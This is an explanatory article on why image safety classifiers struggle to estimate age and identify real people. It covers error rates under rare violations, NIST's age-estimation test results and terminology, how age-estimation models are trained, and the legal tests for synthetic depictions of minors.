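# Why image safety classifiers fail on age estimation and real-person identification

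## What image safety classifiers decide and how their errors are counted

An image safety classifier is software that scores an image against a rule, such as "shows a minor" or "is sexual". Companies that generate, edit or host images use these classifiers because there are far more images than human moderators could review. The scores feed guardrails, which are checks that block, alter or report requests or images in a working product. Some classifiers are narrow programs that answer one question. Others are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, so they can judge an image against a written policy.

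For sexual imagery, a guardrail has to determine whether a picture is sexual, whether the person in it is a minor, and whether the person is real and, if so, agreed to the image. Nudity is visible in the picture. Age and identity depend on facts outside it, such as a date of birth, so the picture gives only indirect evidence of either, and it doesn't show whether the person consented.

### One picture, several rules

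Most rules depend on a combination of these answers. Most services allow photos of a child's birthday party and portraits of politicians, and many websites legally host adult pornography.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual material that shows a minor. Whether the minor has to be real depends on the law. In the United Kingdom, the minor does not have to be real. The glossary in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), published by the British communications regulator Ofcom, counts drawings and pseudo-photographs (computer-made images that pass for photographs) as CSAM. For non-consensual intimate imagery, the person shown can be any age but must be real and must not have consented. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on detecting such images describes the British offence as sharing, or threatening to share, intimate images without consent.

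Companies write their own rules on top of the law, and these can be more complicated. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the company's video generator, Sora, launched with a rule that rejected uploaded pictures of realistic children but allowed cartoons or sketches of children if they were not sexual. When a written request mentioned a minor, OpenAI applied much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content rather than refusing the request outright. The judgment about age therefore changed how strictly the software treated sexual content. The upload rule depended on whether a child looked realistic, not on whether the child existed, so a convincing synthetic child would count as realistic.

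Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which covers an image generator that Google offered to software developers, lists separate filter codes for "Child", "Celebrity" and "Sexual", plus a joint code for "Celebrity or child". It has no code for a recognisable private individual. Firebase's *ImagenPersonFilterLevel* gives June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Imagen and points developers to the Gemini image models as the replacement. Google Cloud's policy for those models forbids child sexual abuse, non-consensual intimate imagery and sexually explicit content as separate but overlapping items. A blanket ban on explicit pictures makes age and identity matter less, because the service blocks such pictures regardless of who they show. Age and identity still determine whether the company has a crime to report and how a service treats milder pictures that it would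 permit of a fictional adult.

A classifier cannot determine consent from an image alone. A picture that a couple made for themselves can be identical, bit for bit, to a copy that one of them posted out of spite. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a commentary from a British technology-law society, makes the general point that automated tools have access only to the user's post and perhaps some other data from the same platform, while the fact that determines whether the user is guilty may lie elsewhere. Better image analysis cannot fix this, but companies can use a substitute for consent, such as refusing certain edits of any real person. The software then has to determine who is real.

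### Where the checks sit in an image generator

The owner of an image generator can stop an image at several stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September) describe much the same sequence.

Software first checks a user's chat request against policy and can refuse it before anything reaches the image model. In the April version, text safety classifiers did this; by September, OpenAI was using large language models.

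If the request gets past that point, a second program, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the prompt and any picture the user has uploaded. If it finds a violation, the image generator doesn't run. The September card also mentions analyzing the prompt and uploaded picture together to catch malicious edits. This is a sensible addition because a holiday snapshot and a short instruction can each look harmless when checked separately.

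The same safety model then checks the finished image before the user sees it. This catches generated content that the user did not obviously ask for in the prompt.

The last step is monitoring, which happens after the event. OpenAI reports that it has broadened its offline monitoring, but it gives details mainly for biological misuse. There, automated systems and human reviewers look back over conversations, and the company suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. On minors, it says only that it runs several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories.

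The evidence differs at each point. A prompt may state an age, which software can read easily, but the user may leave it out or lie. An uploaded photograph may well show a living person, so identity and consent matter most there. The finished image may show a person who does not exist and therefore has no date of birth, only an apparent age, which is the age observers would guess.

A service that only hosts pictures has fewer chances to intervene. It has no prompt to check and can't refuse a request before the image is made, and it often has little information about where the image came from.

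### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Many classifiers return a score rather than a yes or no. In a sample response in Google's Imagen documentation, a picture scores 0.1 for "Porn" and 0.2 for "Violence". A person or company has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the answer changes from no to yes.

Google leaves part of the choice to its customers. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes three levels for developers, roughly block most, block some and block few. Google calls the strictest setting the highest safety threshold, but it has the lowest cut-off, because it blocks everything with a low score or above. The loosest setting blocks fewer requests, and Google warns that it may let more objectionable content through. A separate setting lets the developer permit people of all ages, adults only, or nobody. To apply "adults only", the system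 must judge the age of every person it draws.

Wherever the threshold sits, the guardrail can go wrong in two ways. A missed violation is an image that breaks the rule and gets through; statisticians call it a false negative. A wrongful flag is an acceptable image that the guardrail blocks or reports, a false positive. Three rates follow from counting these, and Ofcom's glossary defines them in the usual way:

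- Recall is the number of violations caught, divided by all the violations there were.
- Precision is the number of violations caught, divided by everything flagged.
- The wrongful-flag rate (Ofcom's "false positive rate") is the number of wrongful flags, divided by all the acceptable images.

When violations are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the wrongful-flag rate is low. That rate is the fraction of acceptable images that are flagged, whereas the fraction of flags that are right is calculated over flagged images only.

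### What happens when violations are rare

The base rate is how common violations are among all the images that a guardrail checks. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a classifier has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable images, which sounds respectable. Here is what it does with a million images:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 95 | 5 | 100 |
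| Acceptable images | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All images | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9%, so about 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. This happens without any malfunction, because harmless pictures so outnumber violating ones that flagging 1% of the harmless pictures produces far more flags than catching 95% of the violating ones. For half its flags to be right at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless pictures, instead of 1 in 100.

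Overall accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, is misleading here. The classifier in the example is right about 99.0% of the time, but a program that flagged nothing would be right 99.99% of the time and catch no violations.

A precision figure means little without the base rate. In the Sora system card, OpenAI reported a precision of about 81% for its under-18 classifier, on a test set in which nearly a third of the pictures showed realistic children. If realistic children made up only 1 image in 100, with the same error rates and the same mix of other pictures, precision would drop to about 8%.

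Test sets tend to contain a high share of violations because recall can't be measured from only a few. In its proposals for testing detection technology, Ofcom said it might include a higher share of illegal content of this sort than most services have, since it is rare on them. It also wanted extra "near-neighbours", which are acceptable images that resemble the forbidden ones, such as adult pornography in a test for child sexual abuse material. These make a test usefully harder but less like ordinary traffic. OpenAI similarly cautions in both of its 2026 cards that it wrote the test prompts to provoke violations and that they do not represent what users normally ask for.

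The harm from low precision depends on what a flag triggers. Someone whose generated picture is wrongly blocked has to try again and may be irritated. But if a flag closes an account or sends a report to the authorities, each of the 9,999 wrongful flags in the table is a potential accusation, and no company could responsibly act on them without further review.

That other look can come from a second classifier. If the 10,094 flagged images go through another check with the same error rates, and the two checks err independently, about 90 violating images and 100 acceptable ones remain. Precision rises from under 1% to about 47%, but the system misses roughly five more violations. Assuming independence is optimistic, because both classifiers are liable to misjudge the same young-looking 22-year-old. A rule that flags an image only if it is judged both sexual and under-age has the same structure,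 and it misses a violating image if either judgment is wrong.

The other way to combine two checks is to block whatever either one flags. OpenAI counts recall for Images 2.0 this way, treating a violating image as caught if either the prompt check or the image check would have stopped it. Adding a check can raise both recall and the rate of wrongful blocks, but can't lower either. Two checks that each block 1% of acceptable requests will together block between 1% and 2% of them.

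### A "false positive" at NIST is a missed violation in moderation

Much of the best evidence on age comes from large public tests of software that estimates age from faces, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's terminology can easily mislead readers who come from content moderation.

NIST considers age checks at a shop or website, where the law sets a minimum age, say 18. Because estimates are imprecise, the operator picks a higher challenge age, often 25, and asks anyone who appears younger than that for further proof. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, define a false positive as a person under the legal age whom the software estimates to be at or above the challenge age, and a false negative as a person of legal age whom it estimates to be below the challenge age.

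In *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother (2025) instruct developers that the optional age check should return a score that rises with the likelihood that the person is over the age limit. A "positive" result therefore means that the person is old enough, whereas in moderation it means that the image breaks the rule.

| What the software does | NIST's age tests | Content moderation |
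|---|---|---|
| Passes a minor as an adult | False positive | False negative, or missed violation |
| Treats an adult as possibly under-age | False negative | False positive, or wrongful flag |

OpenAI's Sora card uses the moderators' convention, so its "false positives" are adults and cartoon children whom the classifier mistook for realistic children. In a NIST report, a low false positive rate means instead that few minors passed as adults. NIST was still using this convention in results it updated in April 2026. "Minor-passed-as-adult rate" is a clumsier name for NIST's measure, but it is unambiguous.

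An age error causes a moderation error only when it changes how a service's rules apply to the image. If a classifier mistakes a 30-year-old in a business suit for a teenager, and the service allows ordinary pictures of teenagers, the mistake has no effect. But the same mistake about a lawful sexual image of an adult may lead to a false report of child abuse.

### Moving the threshold

With a given classifier, an operator can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. The NIST figures below show this trade-off for a prototype that the British company Yoti submitted in 2023, tested on photographs from US immigration offices with a legal age of 18. Hanaoka and colleagues averaged the minors' results over ages 13 to 17, giving the most weight to older teenagers on the assumption that they are more likely to try to pass as adults. They averaged the adults' results evenly over ages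 18 to 71.

| Challenge age | Minors passed as adults | Adults challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| 28 | 1.1% | 13.7% |
| 31 | 0.3% | 19.9% |

Raising the challenge age from 22 to 31 cuts the share of minors who get through from about 1 in 14 to about 1 in 330, but it raises the share of adults who are challenged from about 1 in 21 to 1 in 5. NIST counts each of these adult challenges as an error, even when the adult is a 19-year-old who looks 19. Hanaoka and colleagues make no exception for people just over the limit, though one might argue that they should expect a challenge, since the challenge policy exists only because the technology is imperfect.

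A high challenge age is tolerable in a shop because an adult who is wrongly challenged can show ID and buy the wine. When a moderation system uses a high challenge age, a wrongly challenged adult in an image has no quick way to prove their age, so the service must block the image, allow it, or send it to a human reviewer.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting recall against the wrongful-flag rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, but getting a better curve requires a better classifier or more information. Adding checks involves the same tradeoff. When OpenAI (2025) added refusals by the chat model to the blocking already in place for GPT-4o's image generator, unsafe outputs fell and refusals of acceptable requests rose.

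The right point on the curve depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common violations are, so mathematics alone can't settle it. The British regulator Ofcom addresses this choice in its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). The amendments deal with hash matching, which recognises copies of a known image by a compact fingerprint and involves the same trade-off when near-matches are accepted. Ofcom asks services to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", taking into account how common the abuse is on their platform, what share of their flags are false and how well they can identify the false ones. They should record how they struck the balance and review performance at least every six months. In draft guidance on human review, Ofcom adds that a service which tunes its matching towards recall will probably need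 people to review a larger share of what it detects. At the error rates in the million-image example, reviewing every flag would mean looking at 10,094 pictures to find 95 violations.

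## How software estimates age from an image, and what a face cannot show

Most age estimators find the face, align it, extract features from it and convert those features into an age. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) presents a typical one, SwinAge, in detail. SwinAge estimates ages from enrolment photographs for Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, so that staff can recheck applicants whose declared date of birth seems wrong.

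### From photograph to features

First, a detector finds the face and locates five landmarks on it: the centres of the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. The program then rotates, shifts and resizes the picture so that the landmarks fall close to standard positions in a frame of 112 by 112 pixels. On a test set of about 283,000 photographs, this alignment reduced the mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of years between the estimate and the recorded age, from 3.77 to 2.94. The method depends on the person roughly facing the camera, and it distorts faces that are turned to the side.

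Next, a neural network turns the aligned face into features, a long list of numbers that describe shapes and textures. Athar and colleagues took a network that other researchers had trained to recognise people, left it unchanged, and trained a smaller network on its output, using 1.45 million enrolment photographs. When they also trained the larger network, the error fell by only 0.03 years.

A mistake in an early step affects every later step. In a collection of celebrity photographs, SwinAge estimated that one person with a recorded age of 60 was less than a year old, and that a 16-year-old was 75. Athar and colleagues attribute such errors to wrong labels or faulty face detection. If the detector finds no face, a program that relies on the face alone cannot estimate an age.

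### From features to an age

The simplest design, regression, outputs one number. During training, the program compares its estimate ŷ with the recorded age y and adjusts itself to reduce a loss, which is a measure of how bad the error is. A common choice is the squared error:

L = (y − ŷ)² / 2

Under squared error, a 30-year mistake adds 100 times as much to the loss as a 3-year mistake. The estimate that minimizes this loss is the average age of everyone in the training data who has a similar look, so uncertain estimates move toward the middle. If half the people with a certain look are 16 and half are 20, the best estimate is 18, which is wrong for all of them. When the data contain far more adults than children, the average for an ambiguous young face tends to be too high.

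Versions of SwinAge tuned to seven photo collections overestimated the ages of people under 20 in every collection. The error was 0.3 years on the Indian ID photographs and 5.8 years on a set of celebrity photographs, where styling probably contributed. Overestimation is the more dangerous error for a moderation system because it can lead the system to treat minors as adults.

SwinAge starts its training with squared error and gradually switches to a loss that levels off:

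L = (1 − λ) · (y − ŷ)² / 2 + λ · (1 − exp(−(y − ŷ)² / 2σ²))

Here λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and σ is 3 years. By the end, the penalty is 0.39 for an error of 3 years and 1 for an error of 30 years, so the larger error counts only about two and a half times as much. This stops typing errors in the records from dominating the training. But the program can't distinguish a typing error from a person who looks nothing like their age, so it learns less from both.

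Ordinal ranking replaces the single estimate with a series of questions: older than 0, older than 1, and so on. For each age k, the program outputs q(k), its probability that the person is older than k. The loss adds up the errors on all the questions:

L = −Σ [b(k) · log q(k) + (1 − b(k)) · log(1 − q(k))]

where b(k) is 1 if the person really is older than k and 0 otherwise. The estimated age is the number of questions for which q(k) is above one half. A 17-year-old should get 17 yeses, from "older than 0?" to "older than 16?". This design makes use of the order of ages: calling a 17-year-old 18 gets one answer wrong, while calling them 40 gets 23 wrong. The answers can contradict each other, for example if "older than 20" comes out as more likely than "older than 18", so some later versions force q(k) never to rise as k increases.

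An ordinal loss mainly helps a model avoid large errors. *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images* (2026) reports results on photos sorted into eight age groups. A model without an ordinal loss picked the correct group most often, 57.6% of the time, while a model with one was best at getting within one group of the correct answer, at 95.2%. One of the groups runs from 15 to 20, so even a correct answer can leave open whether the person is a minor.

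Other programs output a whole distribution, with a probability p(a) for every age a. They can still report a single age by taking the average, ŷ = Σ a · p(a). The crudest way to train them is to treat each age as a separate category, with the loss −log p(y), which takes no account of the fact that 18 is closer to 17 than 40 is. Label-distribution learning instead spreads the recorded age into a narrow bell curve t(a) centred on y, and penalises the difference between the two curves:

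L = Σ t(a) · log(t(a) / p(a))

For moderation, a distribution is more useful than a single number, because adding up the probabilities for ages under 18 gives the chance that the person is a minor. Suppose one face gets probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% for ages 18, 19 and 20, and another gets 20% each for 15, 17, 19, 21 and 23. Both average 19, so a guardrail that receives only that number treats them alike. But the first has no chance of being under 18, while the second has a 40% chance if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of such faces belong to minors.

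Vision-language models need no special output design because they can write an age in reply to a question. Athar and colleagues tested three without extra training. The models' MAEs on the Indian photographs were between 4.2 and 5.1 years, compared with 2.9 for SwinAge, which had the advantage of training on photographs from the same source.

NIST's tests include an optional check of whether a person is over an age limit. Hanaoka and colleagues found that none of the classifiers dedicated to this check did better than an age estimator, even though an estimator has to cover every age. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the picture, not from whether the software has to give an age or a yes-or-no answer.

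### What the body adds

MiVOLO, an age estimator from 2023, processes a face crop and a body crop of each person together. When the face is small, turned away or partly hidden, the body still carries some information about age. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*, Nowak (2026) built a newer version of MiVOLO into a research prototype for detecting children in workplace video.

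Body proportions are a good guide for telling a 6-year-old from a 26-year-old. They help much less in telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, because most people have reached or nearly reached their adult height by 17. The body crop also includes clothing, which a network may learn to rely on even though adults can wear school uniforms and children can dress to look older.

Seeing the body as well as the face doesn't make up for a lack of children in the training data. Nowak trained a separate model for ages 0 to 12, which had a mean absolute error of 1.9 years on a validation set of children. Widely used open-source programs were off by 18.7 to 22.9 years on crops of children's faces, and systematically estimated adult ages for children. During a seventeen-day trial on a farm in Zimbabwe, camera placement mattered more than model quality, and people could not check the age estimates for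 small, backlit faces by eye.

### Why a face does not show a birthday

According to Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026), in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, most of the change in a face between birth and adulthood is in its shape, because parts of the skull grow at different rates. In adults, the most dramatic changes are in the skin, such as wrinkles, age spots and bags under the eyes. By the age of eighteen, most of the change in shape has already happened and the skin has aged little, and no change in the face marks the birthday itself.

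SwinAge's average error was larger for people over 45 than for teenagers. Its MAE was 0.75 years for ages 0 to 5, 2.07 for ages 15 to 20 and roughly 4 for people over 45. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, write that accuracy tends to be poorest for teens and young adults, but SwinAge's average errors don't support this. Teens and young adults are a special case because a legal age limit falls within their age range.

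Some of the error is not due to the software, because how old a person looks (apparent age) can differ from the time since their birth (chronological age). Two people born on the same day may have aged by different amounts. Ganel and colleagues cite evidence that apparent age tracks biological markers of ageing more closely than chronological age does, and a study of identical twins in which differences in how old they looked were related to mortality.

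Software can misjudge the same person's age in the same direction for years. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues ran 33 algorithms on 1,991 of his pictures. Their mean absolute error ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years. The algorithms mostly overestimated his age, often by about the same amount from one year to the next, so averaging over more photographs would reduce the daily variation but wouldn't remove the overestimate. Software can also underestimate age. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), two commercial systems sometimes gave adults with Down syndrome the age range of a child.

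Even X-rays leave some doubt about a person's age. *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination* describes a model that estimates age from hand and wrist X-rays. The model's average error for people aged 15 to 19 was just over 8 months, and the paper recommends reporting a probability that someone is over 18 instead of declaring them an adult or a child.

### Puberty stages as evidence of age

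Courts faced this problem before software companies did, and expert witnesses often relied on signs of puberty. The Tanner scale, named after the British paediatrician James Tanner, divides physical development into five stages, the last of which is adult. Doctors use it to see whether a patient is developing early or late.

The stage of puberty is a poor guide to an unknown age. Children start and finish puberty at very different ages, and most finish well before 18. In Britain around 1970, boys reached the final stage at 14.9 years on average and girls at about 14, and puberty has tended to come earlier since then. A substantial share of adult women are also at a stage that witnesses had treated as a sign of being under 18.

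Tanner objected to this use of his scale in a 1998 letter to *Pediatrics*, written with the paediatric endocrinologist Arlan Rosenbloom. They argued that the stages measure maturity and that estimating chronological age from them is a misuse. Rosenbloom (2015) still cited the letter in *Age estimation based on pictures and videos*, along with an experiment he had published in 2013.

For that experiment, Rosenbloom chose ten pictures of adult women from legal websites that promote youthful-looking performers. He showed them to 16 paediatric endocrinologists, experts in evaluating physical maturity, and asked whether each woman was under 18. They wrongly answered yes in 69% of the 160 judgments. They also disagreed widely about which features mattered.

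He selected the women for looking young, so 69% is not the error rate for adults in general. The set also included no minors, so the experiment can't show how often experts mistake a minor for an adult. But courts are most likely to call an expert when a picture is this ambiguous. In a 2009 US case, federal authorities used the Tanner scale to assert that an adult film actress was a minor, and she had to appear at the trial with documents showing that the films were legal.

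Medical training does not seem to help much. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a study in which forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists did poorly, and no better than lay people, at judging whether physically mature women were over or under 18. *The Use of Age Assessment in the Context of Child Migration*, a paper for paediatricians, advises against relying on physical appearance to determine a child's age. An image classifier can use only the person's physical appearance and surroundings. If it takes the body into account, it may well learn to treat signs of puberty as signs of age, even if its developers do not know about the Tanner scale.

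### People compared with machines

Human reviewers are the usual backstop for an uncertain classifier, so it matters whether they are any better at this. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, compared 21 age-estimation programs with 30 students on 480 photographs of adults, half of them smiling. They concluded that the programs were less accurate and more biased than the students. Averaging their figures over men and women, and over smiling and neutral faces, gives a more mixed picture:

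| Age of the person shown | Average error, 21 programs | Average error, 30 students |
|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 5.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 40–60 | 5.5 years | 6.5 years |
| 60–80 | 8.9 years | 7.2 years |

The programs were more accurate than the students on middle-aged faces, but their accuracy varied widely. On young women with neutral expressions, the average error was 2.3 years for the best program, 8.1 for the worst and about 4.5 for the students. Twelve of the 21 programs beat the students on those pictures, so a company that chose its software well could already have done better than the students in 2022.

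Ganel and colleagues found that by 2026 AI systems made smaller absolute errors than people did, although their estimates were still more biased for middle-aged and old faces. Both people and AI systems overestimate the age of young adults, by about four years on average, and underestimate the age of old ones, by about five. A human reviewer and a classifier are therefore liable to be wrong about the same face in the same direction, so the reviewer is not an independent check in the way that a birth certificate would be.

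Both comparisons used adult faces, so they don't settle whether a trained moderator or a current program is better at telling a 16-year-old from a 19-year-old.

### Where the training ages come from

An age estimator learns from photographs labeled with ages, and those labels vary in quality. Some come from official documents, some from the person photographed, and some from a stranger's guess. Others are intended to give apparent age, or how old the person looks, which researchers get by averaging many observers' guesses.

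SwinAge is an extreme case because it is meant to detect false ages but was trained on records that may contain them. There is good reason to suspect some of the records. Athar and colleagues cite an Indian government audit of welfare payments that found more than 95,000 recipients who did not meet the age rules, including 57,394 people under 60 who were drawing old-age pensions. The study takes the age label for every photograph from the declared date of birth. As Athar and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained this way learns to reproduce the recorded ages. The MAE of 2.94 years therefore measures how closely its estimates match declared ages, not true ones.

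Scattered false declarations do limited damage because accurate records outnumber them and SwinAge's loss gives less weight to large errors. Consistent false declarations do more damage. If many 16-year-olds in one district claimed to be 18, the model would learn to associate their appearance with being 18 in that district, and it would pass the next 16-year-old there who made the same claim. Testing would not reveal the problem, because the test set contains the same false dates.

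The flags have the same weakness. A gap of more than 10 years between declared and estimated age flags 1.5% of the test records, and a gap of more than 5 years flags 19.5%. These data don't show how many of the flags are right. Athar and colleagues suggest separating the results by how each date of birth was documented, and checking whether a resident's own records are consistent over time. In the actual system, a flag only leads to a manual check, and the declared age stands in the meantime. A company that trained a classifier on the ages its users had typed into their profiles would have a similar problem, probably with less documentation to check those ages against.

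Even when the dates of birth are right, a model's estimates may be closer to people's apparent ages than to their true ages. One public photo collection gives both ages for each person. SwinAge had trained largely on dates of birth, but its MAE on this collection was 4.75 years against true ages and 4.22 against apparent ages.

### People who have no date of birth

A person invented by an image generator has only an apparent age, so bias and MAE have no meaning. But one can still ask several observers to guess the age and measure how closely they agree. A measure that Ganel and colleagues proposed for real faces works here because it doesn't use the date of birth. It takes the average distance between each guess and the average guess.

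Suppose five observers estimate a real 45-year-old's age as 39, 40, 41, 42 and 43. The average estimate is 41, so the bias is −4 years. The MAE is 4 years, but the estimates differ from their own average by only 1.2 years on average. If the person were synthetic, there would be no true age from which to calculate bias or MAE, but the spread of the estimates could still be measured. For generated images of people who look about 18, a useful test set would record this disagreement, for instance as the share of observers who thought the person was a minor, instead of assigning each image to one category.

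The law also relies on appearance. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if "the impression conveyed" is that the person shown is a child. A "predominant impression" is enough, even if some of the physical characteristics are those of an adult. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 applies a very similar test to drawings and other images that don't look like photographs, and it expressly includes imaginary people.

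US federal law considers both apparent age and realism. Its definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" sexually explicit images of a minor, meaning that "an ordinary person viewing the depiction would conclude" that it shows an actual minor. The definition of "indistinguishable" excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A separate statute on obscene images covers those too, and it applies even if the minor does not exist.

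None of these tests specifies how many observers have to agree. They also mean that the same face can require different decisions depending on whether the person is real or invented. A real 17-year-old who looks 21 is a minor, but an invented person with the same face would ordinarily count as an adult. A real 22-year-old who looks 15 is an adult, but an invented person with that face may legally count as a child. Giving the character's age as 25 in the prompt doesn't change this, because the British test concerns the impression the image conveys and the American test concerns what an ordinary viewer would conclude from it.

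## How large the age errors are around the age of 18

NIST has compared software's age estimates with recorded ages on about eleven million photographs, and the results show how often the software mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult.

### NIST's continuing test

NIST opened the current test to developers in September 2023 and published the first results in May 2024. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own servers. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) describes the photo sets as sequestered, so developers can't train on them. NIST accepts a new version from each developer at most once every four months, so tuning software to the test by trial and error would be slow. By August 2025 the results covered 33 algorithms. These are prototypes, and some may differ from the products their developers sell.

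The photographs are visa pictures from US consulates in Mexico, police mugshots, portraits of applicants at US immigration offices, and webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States. NIST also tested algorithms on the visa pictures in 2014, so the results show how much the software has improved. The best algorithm in 2014 had an MAE of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age 67% of the time. For the 2024 report, Hanaoka and colleagues ran six new algorithms on the same pictures. Five were more accurate than the best 2014 algorithm. The best had an MAE of 3.1 years, a little over a year lower than in 2014, after a decade of research that included the move to deep neural networks.

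Later entries have done better. On immigration-office portraits of people aged 18 to 24, the lowest MAE was 3.0 years among those six algorithms and 2.2 years among all 33 by August 2025.

### Seventeen-year-olds who pass as 25

An average error of two or three years is too large for a check at exactly 18. Operators therefore set a challenge age above 18 and ask anyone who appears younger than that for better evidence, such as an identity document, a credit card or a record held by their mobile phone company. If the challenge age is 25, a 17-year-old passes the estimate only if the software overestimates their age by at least eight years.

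The table shows the share of people at each true age whom four algorithms estimated to be 25 or older. The figures come from the August 2025 results of Hanaoka and colleagues for immigration-office portraits. Idemia's newer entry passed the fewest 17-year-olds, Ondato's newer entry was the median of the 33 algorithms, and Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm passed the most.

| True age | Idemia | Cognitec | Ondato | Hangzhuo AIlu |
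|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 33.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 59.0% |
| 19 | 5.7% | 7.8% | 16.9% | 66.3% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 12.5% | 24.8% | 71.7% |

Passing a person aged 18, 19 or 20 is an error only where the legal limit is 21, as it is for buying alcohol in the United States. Each figure is an average over twelve groups, defined by sex and region of birth, and the rates differ considerably between groups.

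How many 17-year-olds get through depends heavily on the algorithm. The best algorithms let through about 1 in 50, the median about 1 in 13, and the worst more than half. Fifteen of the 33 let through more than 10%. So if a company says only that it uses facial age estimation with a challenge age of 25, readers learn very little about how many minors get through.

The rates rise smoothly with age, without a jump at 18. Ondato's algorithm passed 7.8% of 17-year-olds and 10.7% of 18-year-olds, so it treated people on either side of the legal cutoff almost alike. Because the rates rise steeply, a developer could make the algorithm look better by testing it only on 14-year-olds, where its error rate was 1.5%, about a fifth of the rate at 17. Hanaoka and colleagues warn about this and advise anyone testing a working system to use a realistic mix of ages and sexes.

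NIST's weighted summary figures are useful for comparing one threshold with another, but they are a poor guide to the number of minors who get through. For Yoti's 2023 prototype at a challenge age of 25, the weighted figure for ages 13 to 17 was 2.9%. The same prototype passed 1.8% of 14-year-olds, 3.3% of 15-year-olds, 6.8% of 16-year-olds and 11.0% of 17-year-olds. Even if it had passed no 13-year-olds, a plain average of the five ages would be about 4.6%, and giving more weight to the older teenagers would raise it.

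Raising the challenge age to 28 lowers the error rate of every algorithm. Among 17-year-olds, Idemia's rate falls from 1.9% to 0.7%, Ondato's from 7.8% to 1.8% and Hangzhuo AIlu's from 52.2% to 26.3%. A 17-year-old passes at 28 only if the algorithm overestimates their age by at least 11 years, and the same is true of a 14-year-old at 25. The two rates are similar for most algorithms (1.8% and 1.5% for Ondato's), which suggests that the gap between true age and challenge age matters more than whether the teenager is 14 or 17.

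The lowest error rates have fallen since the first report, in which the best of six algorithms passed 4.7% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. In August 2025 the best algorithm, from Idemia, passed 1.9%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's results of 15 May 2026, a new algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25, 1.7% give or take 1.0. The article doesn't give the ages behind that figure, so it can't be compared directly with Idemia's 1.9%. Still, Dermalog's two algorithms in the August 2025 results passed 13.4% and 15.2% of 17-year-olds, so the new one looks like a large improvement for the company.

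NIST updated the results again on 29 July 2026, according to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026). In September, Singal (2026) wrote in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the rankings change with the weight given to each age, the people tested, the image resolution and the threshold. Hanaoka and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that no algorithm was best at everything.

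### What a higher challenge age costs adults

With a challenge age of 25, even an estimator that always gave the true age would challenge every adult aged 18 to 24. That is 7 of the 54 ages that NIST weights equally, or 13.0%. The table compares three of the algorithms with this benchmark.

| Challenge age | Perfect estimator | Idemia | Ondato | Hangzhuo AIlu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 7.4% | 8.5% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
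| 25 | 13.0% | 14.0% | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| 28 | 18.5% | 19.4% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| 31 | 24.1% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 19.6% |

Idemia's algorithm challenges only about one percentage point more adults than a perfect one would. Nearly all of the adults it challenges are affected because of the decision to challenge people in their early twenties, and better software could hardly reduce their number unless it also allowed the operator to lower the challenge age. Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm challenges fewer adults than a perfect estimator would, but only because it often overestimates the ages of people in their late teens and early twenties. These overestimates are also why it lets so many minors through.

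The equal weighting makes the share of adults challenged look small, because most people between 18 and 71 are well over 25. On a service whose adult users were spread evenly between 18 and 34, a perfect estimator with a challenge age of 25 would challenge 41% of them.

### An average error of 2.5 years can mislead

News stories and vendors often report accuracy as a single average error. CaraComp's *Meta Age Verification* (2026), an explainer from a company that sells face recognition, puts the average error of the best systems at around 2.5 years near the 16-to-18 boundary. Hanaoka and colleagues write that mean absolute error (MAE) "is not an appropriate metric" for age checks, because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high.

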